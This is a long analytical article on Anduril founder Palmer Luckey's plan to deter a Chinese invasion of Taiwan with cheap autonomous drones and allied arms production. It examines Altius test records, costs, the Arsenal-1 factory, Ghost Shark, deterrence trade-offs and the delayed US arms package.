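The closest precedent for Luckey's plan is in the Black Sea, where Ukrainian drone boats have sunk large Russian warships. On land, drones have also helped a smaller army hold off a larger one by exposing any advance and inflicting heavy losses on it. CNAS studied the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine and found that drones worked best alongside other weapons, especially artillery. It concluded that drones alone would not win a war over Taiwan.

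Distance limits which drones are useful. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and many of the small drones used at the Ukrainian front could join the fight only in the last few kilometers of a crossing. Drones with longer range need more fuel and better navigation, so they cost more. Taiwan can launch from its own coast, but American forces would mostly come from much farther away. CNAS therefore suggested storing short- and medium-range drones in Taiwan before a war, despite the political risk.

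The sea helps the defender because an invasion depends on a limited number of large ships, and losing ten of them matters far more than losing ten trucks. But warships carry better air defenses than trucks do, and waves and weather make them harder to hit.

Ukraine also makes far more drones than Taiwan. Pettyjohn and Campbell put Ukrainian output at about 200,000 a month and Taiwan's at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year. Ukraine makes that many in about a day and a half. Taiwan aims to make 180,000 a year by 2028. Russia copied Ukraine's ideas and then outproduced it, and China would start with the world's largest commercial drone industry.

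Ukraine's success provides little evidence of how well Anduril's own drones work. A Ukrainian deputy prime minister said that 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (November 2025).

### The test record

Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss the drones' performance with Reuters, although Britain's defense ministry said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a recent delivery. In US Air Force trials in Florida that November, one Altius nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground and another spiraled to earth soon afterward. Neither faced enemy fire or jamming, so the crashes raise doubts about basic reliability.

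The performance of an earlier Anduril drone, the Ghost, is more relevant to a war with China. Anduril sent about 40 to Ukraine early in the war there, and Russian electronic warfare caused them serious trouble. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how jammed satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Autonomy alone doesn't fix this, because a drone without a pilot still needs a way to determine its position. Anduril says the Ghost X, which reached Ukraine in December 2023, solved the problems.

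In May 2025, the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats that ran on Anduril's Lattice software when the boats rejected their commands and went idle, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which recounts reporting from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors criticized Anduril in a follow-up report. The incident points to a weakness in Luckey's argument about jamming. Weapons that share software can share a fault, so one bug may stop a whole fleet, just as a broken radio link would.

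Anduril called the failures reported by Reuters "isolated examples" and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. It runs thousands of tests a year and expects many to fail, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. After a software fault made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously, for example, engineers fixed it and the drone flew two days later. Frequent failures are normal for a prototype but harder to excuse in a drone that the company describes as ready for battle. Chief executive Brian Schimpf said in Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* that people look for ways to "knock you down" when you disrupt an industry, but rivals' motives don't explain why the boats stopped.

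In February 2026, *Weekly Arms Update* (O'Connor, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) relayed press reports that only two of five Altius-600M drones had succeeded in Taiwan's first live-fire tests. The army replied that the drones were performing normally. Five drones are too few to establish a success rate, because two successes in five are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent.

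On June 3 the same model hit every target in its first live-fire test at sea. Lin reported that the targets were floating platforms. Army Recognition's *Taiwan's Altius 600M First Sea Strike Test* (2026) says the drone circled, searched for the target and identified it, and that operators then received an order to fire before it attacked. The test shows that Taiwanese crews can complete the whole sequence over water, but not that the drone can get past a warship's defenses or find a moving ship among decoys. It also didn't test the kind of autonomy Luckey says he needs, because a human authorized the strike. Neither account gives the number of shots. If there were only three, a drone that hits 37 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of hitting with all of them.

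### What the weapons cost and who is building them

Kadidal's *Taiwan acquires first batch of Altius-600M loitering munitions* put the proposed sale of up to 291 drones at about $300 million, or roughly $1.03 million each. The price includes training, support equipment and maintenance, so the drone itself costs less. A later package of 2,032 Altius drones, most of them the larger 700M, came to $1.1 billion, or about $540,000 each.

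Small Ukrainian attack drones typically cost a few thousand dollars at most, so the price of one Altius-600M in the first package would buy hundreds of them. But they can't do the same job, because the Altius can fly 440 km and circle for more than four hours. The whole Altius weighs 9 to 12 kg, while Pettyjohn and Campbell want warheads of 50 to 100 kg for attacks on ships far from shore, and even those probably wouldn't sink one. The Altius-600M is therefore better suited to attacking landing craft than destroyers. It costs about a third as much as a Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, so it isn't a cheap substitute.

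Luckey told the Hoover audience that Anduril's most mature products sell for a tenth of what competitors charge and still earn a profit margin of about 40 percent. If so, the company has some room to cut prices. The Barracuda-500 cruise missile may be a better test of his argument than the Altius, since Anduril designed it as a cheap long-range weapon. *Anduril ramp up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed an agreement in July to expand the missile's production.

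Anduril is relying mainly on Arsenal-1, a factory near Columbus, Ohio, for mass production. The factory started work on the Fury fighter in March 2026 and finished its first aircraft on July 27, according to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*. The line can make up to 150 a year, or about one every two and a half days. In his TED talk, Luckey cited Ford's wartime factory, which built a bomber every 63 minutes, as the model. Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) reported plans to add the Barracuda, the Roadrunner drone interceptor and a classified product by the end of the year.

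Arsenal-1 had just over 300 employees in October, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). Anduril has promised about 4,000 jobs there by 2035. The factory has met its early deadlines for the Fury, but it is still far from producing weapons in the numbers Luckey's scenarios require.

### When AI fights AI

Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger worried that nobody could predict what would happen when AI fighter planes from two countries met, and that the result could be enormous destruction. When the Hoover Institution interviewer raised this with Luckey, he replied that Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots. Luckey said fighter software can be deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same input in the same way, and formally verified, meaning engineers prove mathematically that it follows certain rules.

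Engineers might be able to prove that an aircraft will never fire outside a set area, whatever the enemy does. It is much harder to prove that a system will recognize a destroyer, because nobody can define exactly, in mathematical terms, what every destroyer looks like to a camera. The Belfer Center paper says the deep-learning models needed for full autonomy are too complex for their decisions to be explained in terms people can understand.

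Luckey's reply also misses Kissinger's main point, which was about two systems interacting. Each aircraft reacts to the other, and Anduril can't verify Chinese software it has never seen. Even simple, deterministic programs can produce results that neither owner wanted when they react to each other. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon booksellers were using programs to price the same book about flies. One program set its price slightly below the rival's, and the rival's program set its price about 27 percent above the first seller's. The price passed $23 million even though both programs followed their rules correctly.

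The Air Force unit whose opinion Luckey recommends can describe how the Fury behaves in exercises, but it hasn't flown the aircraft against Chinese AI. Limiting what each side's weapons may do without human involvement would address the danger more directly. In November 2026, Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after their talks mentioned this agreement.

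If launching a drone counts as being "involved," most of the weapons Luckey proposes would qualify. If a person has to approve each strike, jamming could prevent his weapons from attacking at all.

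## Arming Taiwan and Australia instead of fighting for them

Luckey would rather see Taiwanese and Australian crews use these weapons than American crews. He says the United States should stop fighting its allies' wars as the "world police" and become the "world gun store," arming allies who are willing to fight. He thinks Americans won't support another large ground war, so allies need to get weapons on time.

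The United States would have to finish delivering weapons to Taiwan before a war began. Ukraine received most of its American weapons after Russia's full-scale invasion, by road and rail from its western neighbors. But Taiwan is an island, and nobody could resupply it in the CSIS invasion games.

### The porcupine

Luckey wants those deliveries to make Taiwan "a prickly porcupine that nobody wants to step on," as he said in January 2026 in Fox Business' *Defense tech company head calls for turning Taiwan into a 'prickly porcupine'*. William Murray of the US Naval War College proposed a porcupine strategy for Taiwan in 2008, before Anduril existed, because Chinese missiles could destroy the island's expensive ships and aircraft early in a war. Lee Hsi-ming, then Taiwan's top military officer, drew up a similar plan in 2017 built around large numbers of small, mobile weapons, to which Luckey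 adds autonomy.

Luckey told Lin that Taiwan's military doesn't need to be even "a hundredth" of China's. It only has to stop the PLA from crossing the strait, landing large quantities of material and supplying a long occupation. The fraction is rhetorical. *Anduril founder Palmer Luckey wants to arm the U.S.’s allies* (Gordon, 2026) reports that China accounts for 12 percent of the $2.7 trillion the world spends on arms, or about $324 billion a year. A hundredth of that is $3.2 billion, and a single package of American weapons for Taiwan in December 2025 was worth more than three times as much.

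Luckey's point about supply is stronger, because failed resupply was usually the reason China lost in the CSIS war games. But American forces sank many of the Chinese ships in those games, and Luckey wants drones and cheap missiles to replace those forces. His test also leaves out a blockade.

### What Taiwan has received

Most of Taiwan's American weapons come through Foreign Military Sales, which the US government approves and runs. The White House first clears a sale informally with Congress and then sends a formal notification. The sale can go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against it, but contracts, production and delivery can then take years.

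Anduril's first sale moved quickly. Washington approved up to 291 Altius-600M loitering munitions in June 2024, and deliveries ran from August 2025 to March 2026. The army has been practicing with them since. According to *安杜里爾創辦人倡議台灣建「自由堡壘」 公司擴大對台工業合作* (何, 2026), it used dozens in the June exercise where every target was hit. If so, the result is stronger evidence of reliability than it would be with only a handful of shots. In a later exercise, one operator launched two against several targets at sea.

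The next order is much bigger, with 1,554 Altius-700M attack drones and 478 Altius-600 reconnaissance drones for about $1.1 billion in total. It is part of a package of eight sales, worth about $11 billion, that the Trump administration approved in December 2025. Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, classes five of the eight sales, worth about $6.9 billion, as asymmetric, meaning that they suit a weaker defender. An approval sets a maximum for each sale but doesn't mean that anything has shipped, and Euronews (2026) reported in late May that the package had yet to move forward.

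*Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, November 2025 Update* (O'Connor and Gomez, 2025) put the value of American arms approved for Taiwan but not delivered at $21.54 billion. By May 2026 the figure had risen to $29.72 billion, mainly because of the December package, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *Abrams Delivered*. *Abrams Delivered* also cites a Taiwanese report that self-propelled howitzers from that package won't start arriving until 2030, because production capacity is limited and there is a queue of other orders. Luckey can fairly contrast these delays with the Altius, whose quick delivery also supports his case for small weapons that a company can build without a decade of preparation.

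Anduril also opened an office in Taiwan in early 2025 and has connected its Lattice software to Taiwanese systems, Luckey wrote in the *Taipei Times*. It now buys from around 30 Taiwanese companies, and Luckey says its spending with local suppliers will be 15 times as high in 2026 as in 2024. He didn't give the 2024 figure, so the size of the increase in dollars is unclear.

The Barracuda-500 project goes further than buying parts. Taiwan's state weapons developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, showed the missile in September 2025 and said it could assemble an all-Taiwanese supply chain in about 18 months, or by around March 2027. Taiwan would not have to wait in an American production queue for a missile made entirely in Taiwan, so the project is more important to the porcupine strategy than its modest publicity suggests.

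### Ghost Shark in Australia

Luckey's most developed partnership is with Australia. In 2022 the Australian government and Anduril agreed to split the A$140 million cost of developing Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine, and building three prototypes. The first appeared in 2024, ahead of schedule. In September 2025 the government announced a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract (about US$1.1 billion) to build, maintain and improve the submarines. Defence Minister Richard Marles spoke of "dozens" but gave no exact number, and the government expected the first to enter service in January 2026. Anduril builds them in Sydney, with more than 40 Australian companies in the supply chain.

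The Australian government says Ghost Shark will carry out long-range surveillance and strikes, but it keeps the details of the weapons secret. Australia's 2024 defense strategy aims to stop an enemy from projecting power through the country's northern approaches, so in a war the submarines would probably watch the straits and sea lanes there for Chinese ships, and perhaps attack them. Darwin is more than 4,000 km from Taiwan. Ghost Sharks might tie down some Chinese forces during an invasion, but they wouldn't be part of Taiwan's own defenses against a landing.

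Australia shows that an ally can share the cost of an Anduril weapon and make it at home. But it is weak evidence on whether arms can replace an American security commitment, because Australia already has one. The 1951 ANZUS treaty commits the United States and Australia each to act to meet an armed attack on the other in the Pacific. Taiwan has had no such treaty with the United States since 1980.

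### Ten times the weapons Taiwan needs

In June 2026 Luckey proposed that Taiwan become a gun store too. He told Lin that Taiwan will never need enough arms for itself to justify a large weapons industry, so it should make ten times what it needs and export the rest. In wartime it could keep all of it. He also hopes the exports would give Taiwan a second "shield." He said countries care about Taiwan because they depend on its chips, and might care more if they also depended on it for arms.

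The economic part of the argument is sound. A factory that also sells abroad can keep running between Taiwan's orders, retain its workers, and spread its fixed costs over more weapons. The extra output also gives the army finished weapons it can buy quickly if a crisis develops slowly.

Switching the factories over during a war would be much harder, because they would be within range of Chinese missiles and a blockade would cut off imported parts and fuel. In 中央社's *拉奇：樂見台灣能成國防產品出口國 加深各國對台依賴【專訪】* (2026), Luckey called Taiwan one of the very few countries able to make advanced weapons entirely by itself. Taiwan may have the skills to do so, but it still imports many of the parts that matter most for autonomous systems, including flight controllers and AI imaging modules. The government wants to make the critical ones at home by March 2027.

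Arms exports would probably protect Taiwan less than its chip industry does. Nobody can quickly replace Taiwan's most advanced chip factories, whereas a country that buys Taiwanese drones could turn to Ukraine, Turkey or the United States. China would also punish some buyers, as it punishes companies that sell Taiwan weapons, and most governments have no formal relations with Taipei, which would make long-term arms contracts harder. Countries whose armies relied on Taiwanese spare parts would have some reason to care about the island's survival, but probably not enough to fight for it.

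In September, Luckey asked Taiwan to ease its regulatory barriers, Focus Taiwan reported. Taiwan can't remove every legal obstacle, because US law generally requires Washington's permission before another country re-exports American military technology. Even a Taiwanese-made Barracuda might need American approval to reach a third country.

President Lai Ching-te announced a special defense budget of NT$1.25 trillion, about $40 billion, in November 2025, and the opposition parties that control the legislature spent months blocking it. Luckey's article in the *Taipei Times* praised Taiwan's "unshakable resolve" and its record budget without mentioning the dispute. Foreign orders would help a Taiwanese drone maker survive a similar budget dispute, but they wouldn't pay for the army's own stockpile.

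### Would the weapons deter China if Americans stayed home?

In Luckey's TED scenario, American and allied forces fight alongside the drones, but by June 2026 he was describing the force Taiwan needs without mentioning Americans. He hasn't settled on one account of how Taiwan would be defended. He still wants a large, automated US Navy, which would make little sense if the United States planned only to sell weapons.

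The difference matters because Beijing has to consider two possible wars. Its chance of success, as its generals see it, is roughly

*P* = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

where *q* is the chance that the United States fights, *a* is China's chance of beating Taiwan alone and *b* is its chance of beating both. Suppose that *q* is 50 percent, *a* is 80 percent and *b* is 20 percent. Then *P* is 50 percent. If new weapons cut *a* to 60 percent and nothing else changes, *P* falls to 40 percent and Luckey is right that arms help deter. But suppose Beijing reads the gun store as a sign that Americans will stay out, and *q* drops to 20 percent. *P* rises to 52 percent, so Taiwan is better armed and slightly less safe. The numbers are made up, but the danger is real for any policy that presents weapons as a substitute for fighting.

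In a September 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and his colleague David Sacks argued for raising *q*. They wanted Washington to say explicitly that it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan. They thought China had grown too strong for the old policy of strategic ambiguity, under which the United States doesn't say whether it would fight, and that a clear promise would reduce the risk that Beijing miscalculates. But the next president may not want to keep such a promise.

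Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist now at the German Marshall Fund, replied later that month that a guarantee wasn't worth the risk because it might provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. Ambiguity also leaves Taiwan's leaders unsure that the United States would rescue them, which discourages them from declaring independence and gives them a reason to spend on their own defense. Luckey's porcupine plan fits this policy well, as long as Washington doesn't rule out joining the fight.

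Jennifer Kavanagh and Stephen Wertheim come closest to Luckey's idea of the United States as a gun store for its allies. Their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Taiwan Fixation*, argues that Taiwan matters to the United States, but not enough to justify a war with China that could be catastrophic. They would help Taiwan build an effective self-defense, support it from a distance, and prepare Asia so that losing the island wouldn't end America's position there. They accept that Taiwan might lose, a possibility Luckey rarely discusses.

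More weapons can also make Beijing more willing to fight. Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argued in *Foreign Affairs* in late 2023 that military threats deter China only alongside credible assurances that the United States isn't trying to separate Taiwan from it permanently. A leader who expects to lose the island for good if he waits has little reason to hold back, however well armed it becomes. After the December 2025 arms package, China called Taiwan "the first red line that must not be crossed," according to Fox Business. Taiwan's representative in Washington, Alexander Yui, says the weapons prevent a conflict rather than provoke one, as IANS's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026) reported.

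Arming Taiwan could both deter and provoke China, and which effect is larger depends on the weapon and on what Washington says when it sells it. Mines and short-range drones that can only hit an invasion force threaten China less than long-range missiles do, so a "porcupine" defense is among the less provocative ways to arm Taiwan. US intelligence agencies say Beijing's doubts about an invasion rest partly on the risk that America would intervene. The biggest problem with the porcupine approach is timing, because announcing that America will only sell weapons would give up part of that deterrent years before the drones could replace it.

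Luckey has a good reply to anyone who would prefer a U.S. promise to fight for Taiwan. Weapons already on the island will still be there after an American election, and they give a hesitant president time to decide whether to fight, though a president also decides whether Taiwan gets the weapons.

### The $14 billion package

Congress informally cleared a second arms package for Taiwan, worth about $14 billion, in January 2026. It includes air-defense missiles and would be the largest American arms sale to the island. Trump hasn't let it proceed. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May, he said he was keeping it on hold and called it a "very good negotiating chip," Blanchard reported.

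His officials gave different explanations. The administration has said US forces need munitions for the Iran war, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on May 29 that the pause wasn't about stockpiles, according to Taiwan Security Monitor. Trump's own account fits the timing better. Beijing reportedly threatened to cancel Xi's September visit to Washington if Trump approved the sale (*Arms, chips and communiqués*, 2026). One source told the *South China Morning Post* that Trump had considered waiting until the last weeks of his term, and that China hawks had objected strongly. The same report said the announcement might come only after the APEC summit in November and the G20 summit in Florida in December (relayed by 楊, *140 億美元對台軍售將被延至年底處理？*, 2026). Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) also thought the two leaders' remaining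 meetings could delay the sale.

Glaser and Noah Munk wrote in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* that the White House had still not sent Congress a formal notification as of November 9. If the sources were right about the G20, Taiwan should not expect a decision before mid-December.

Glaser and Munk count the current hold as the fourth major disruption to Taiwan arms sales in 21 years, so Washington has held up sales before when it wanted something from Beijing. Ronald Reagan's Six Assurances of 1982 told Taiwan that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales, but they never became law, and Trump says he discussed the sales with Xi "in great detail." Glaser and Munk warn that China now sees the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of sales, and that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier China will be when it ends. They recommend starting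 with a small batch. In October Taiwan's defense minister, Wellington Koo, said he hadn't heard of any plan to split the package, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it has not heard new US arms sales will be ...* (2026).

In September, Luckey complained that the delay was hurting Anduril, but he wouldn't tell Blanchard and other reporters which products it affected. He said only that progress in other areas stops while the package is held up. He then defended Trump, who he said was in a "really difficult" situation. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American technology companies need, and Luckey said other advisers were telling Trump how that would affect consumers.

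Luckey himself described this problem, which is serious for the world gun store approach because China doesn't have to defeat a weapon if it can persuade Washington not to ship it.

He offers allies no protection against that. "I can't reassure them," he told Gordon, because he will never promise to do anything the United States wouldn't. Anduril would stop supporting a customer if the US government told it to: "I'm not willing to go to prison to sell you spare parts." He would even sell to North Korea if the government asked him to. His reason is that elected governments, not executives, should decide foreign policy. That is a reasonable principle for an arms company, but a country that bought its whole defense from Anduril would depend on whoever is US president. Local production reduces the risk, particularly if Taiwan can also maintain the software and make the parts without help.

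### China's sanctions

On December 26, 2025, China sanctioned 20 American defense companies and 10 executives, including Anduril and Luckey, over that month's arms package for Taiwan. The sanctions froze their assets in China and barred them from doing business there. Luckey told Fox Business that Anduril had already been under Chinese sanctions "for years."

China's sanctions seem to have had little practical effect on Luckey. He told Lin that he can't visit China, fly on airlines the Chinese government owns or controls, or change planes in China or Hong Kong, and that he would be arrested if he broke the rules. He has framed the sanctions notice and hung it with his awards. Anduril doesn't sell weapons to China and had been taking on Taiwanese suppliers, so it had little to lose there. A parts maker with large Chinese customers would have more reason to stay away from Taiwan's drone program.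 China's threat to restrict rare earths is more powerful than the sanctions because it puts pressure on the U.S. president, who has to approve arms sales to Taiwan.
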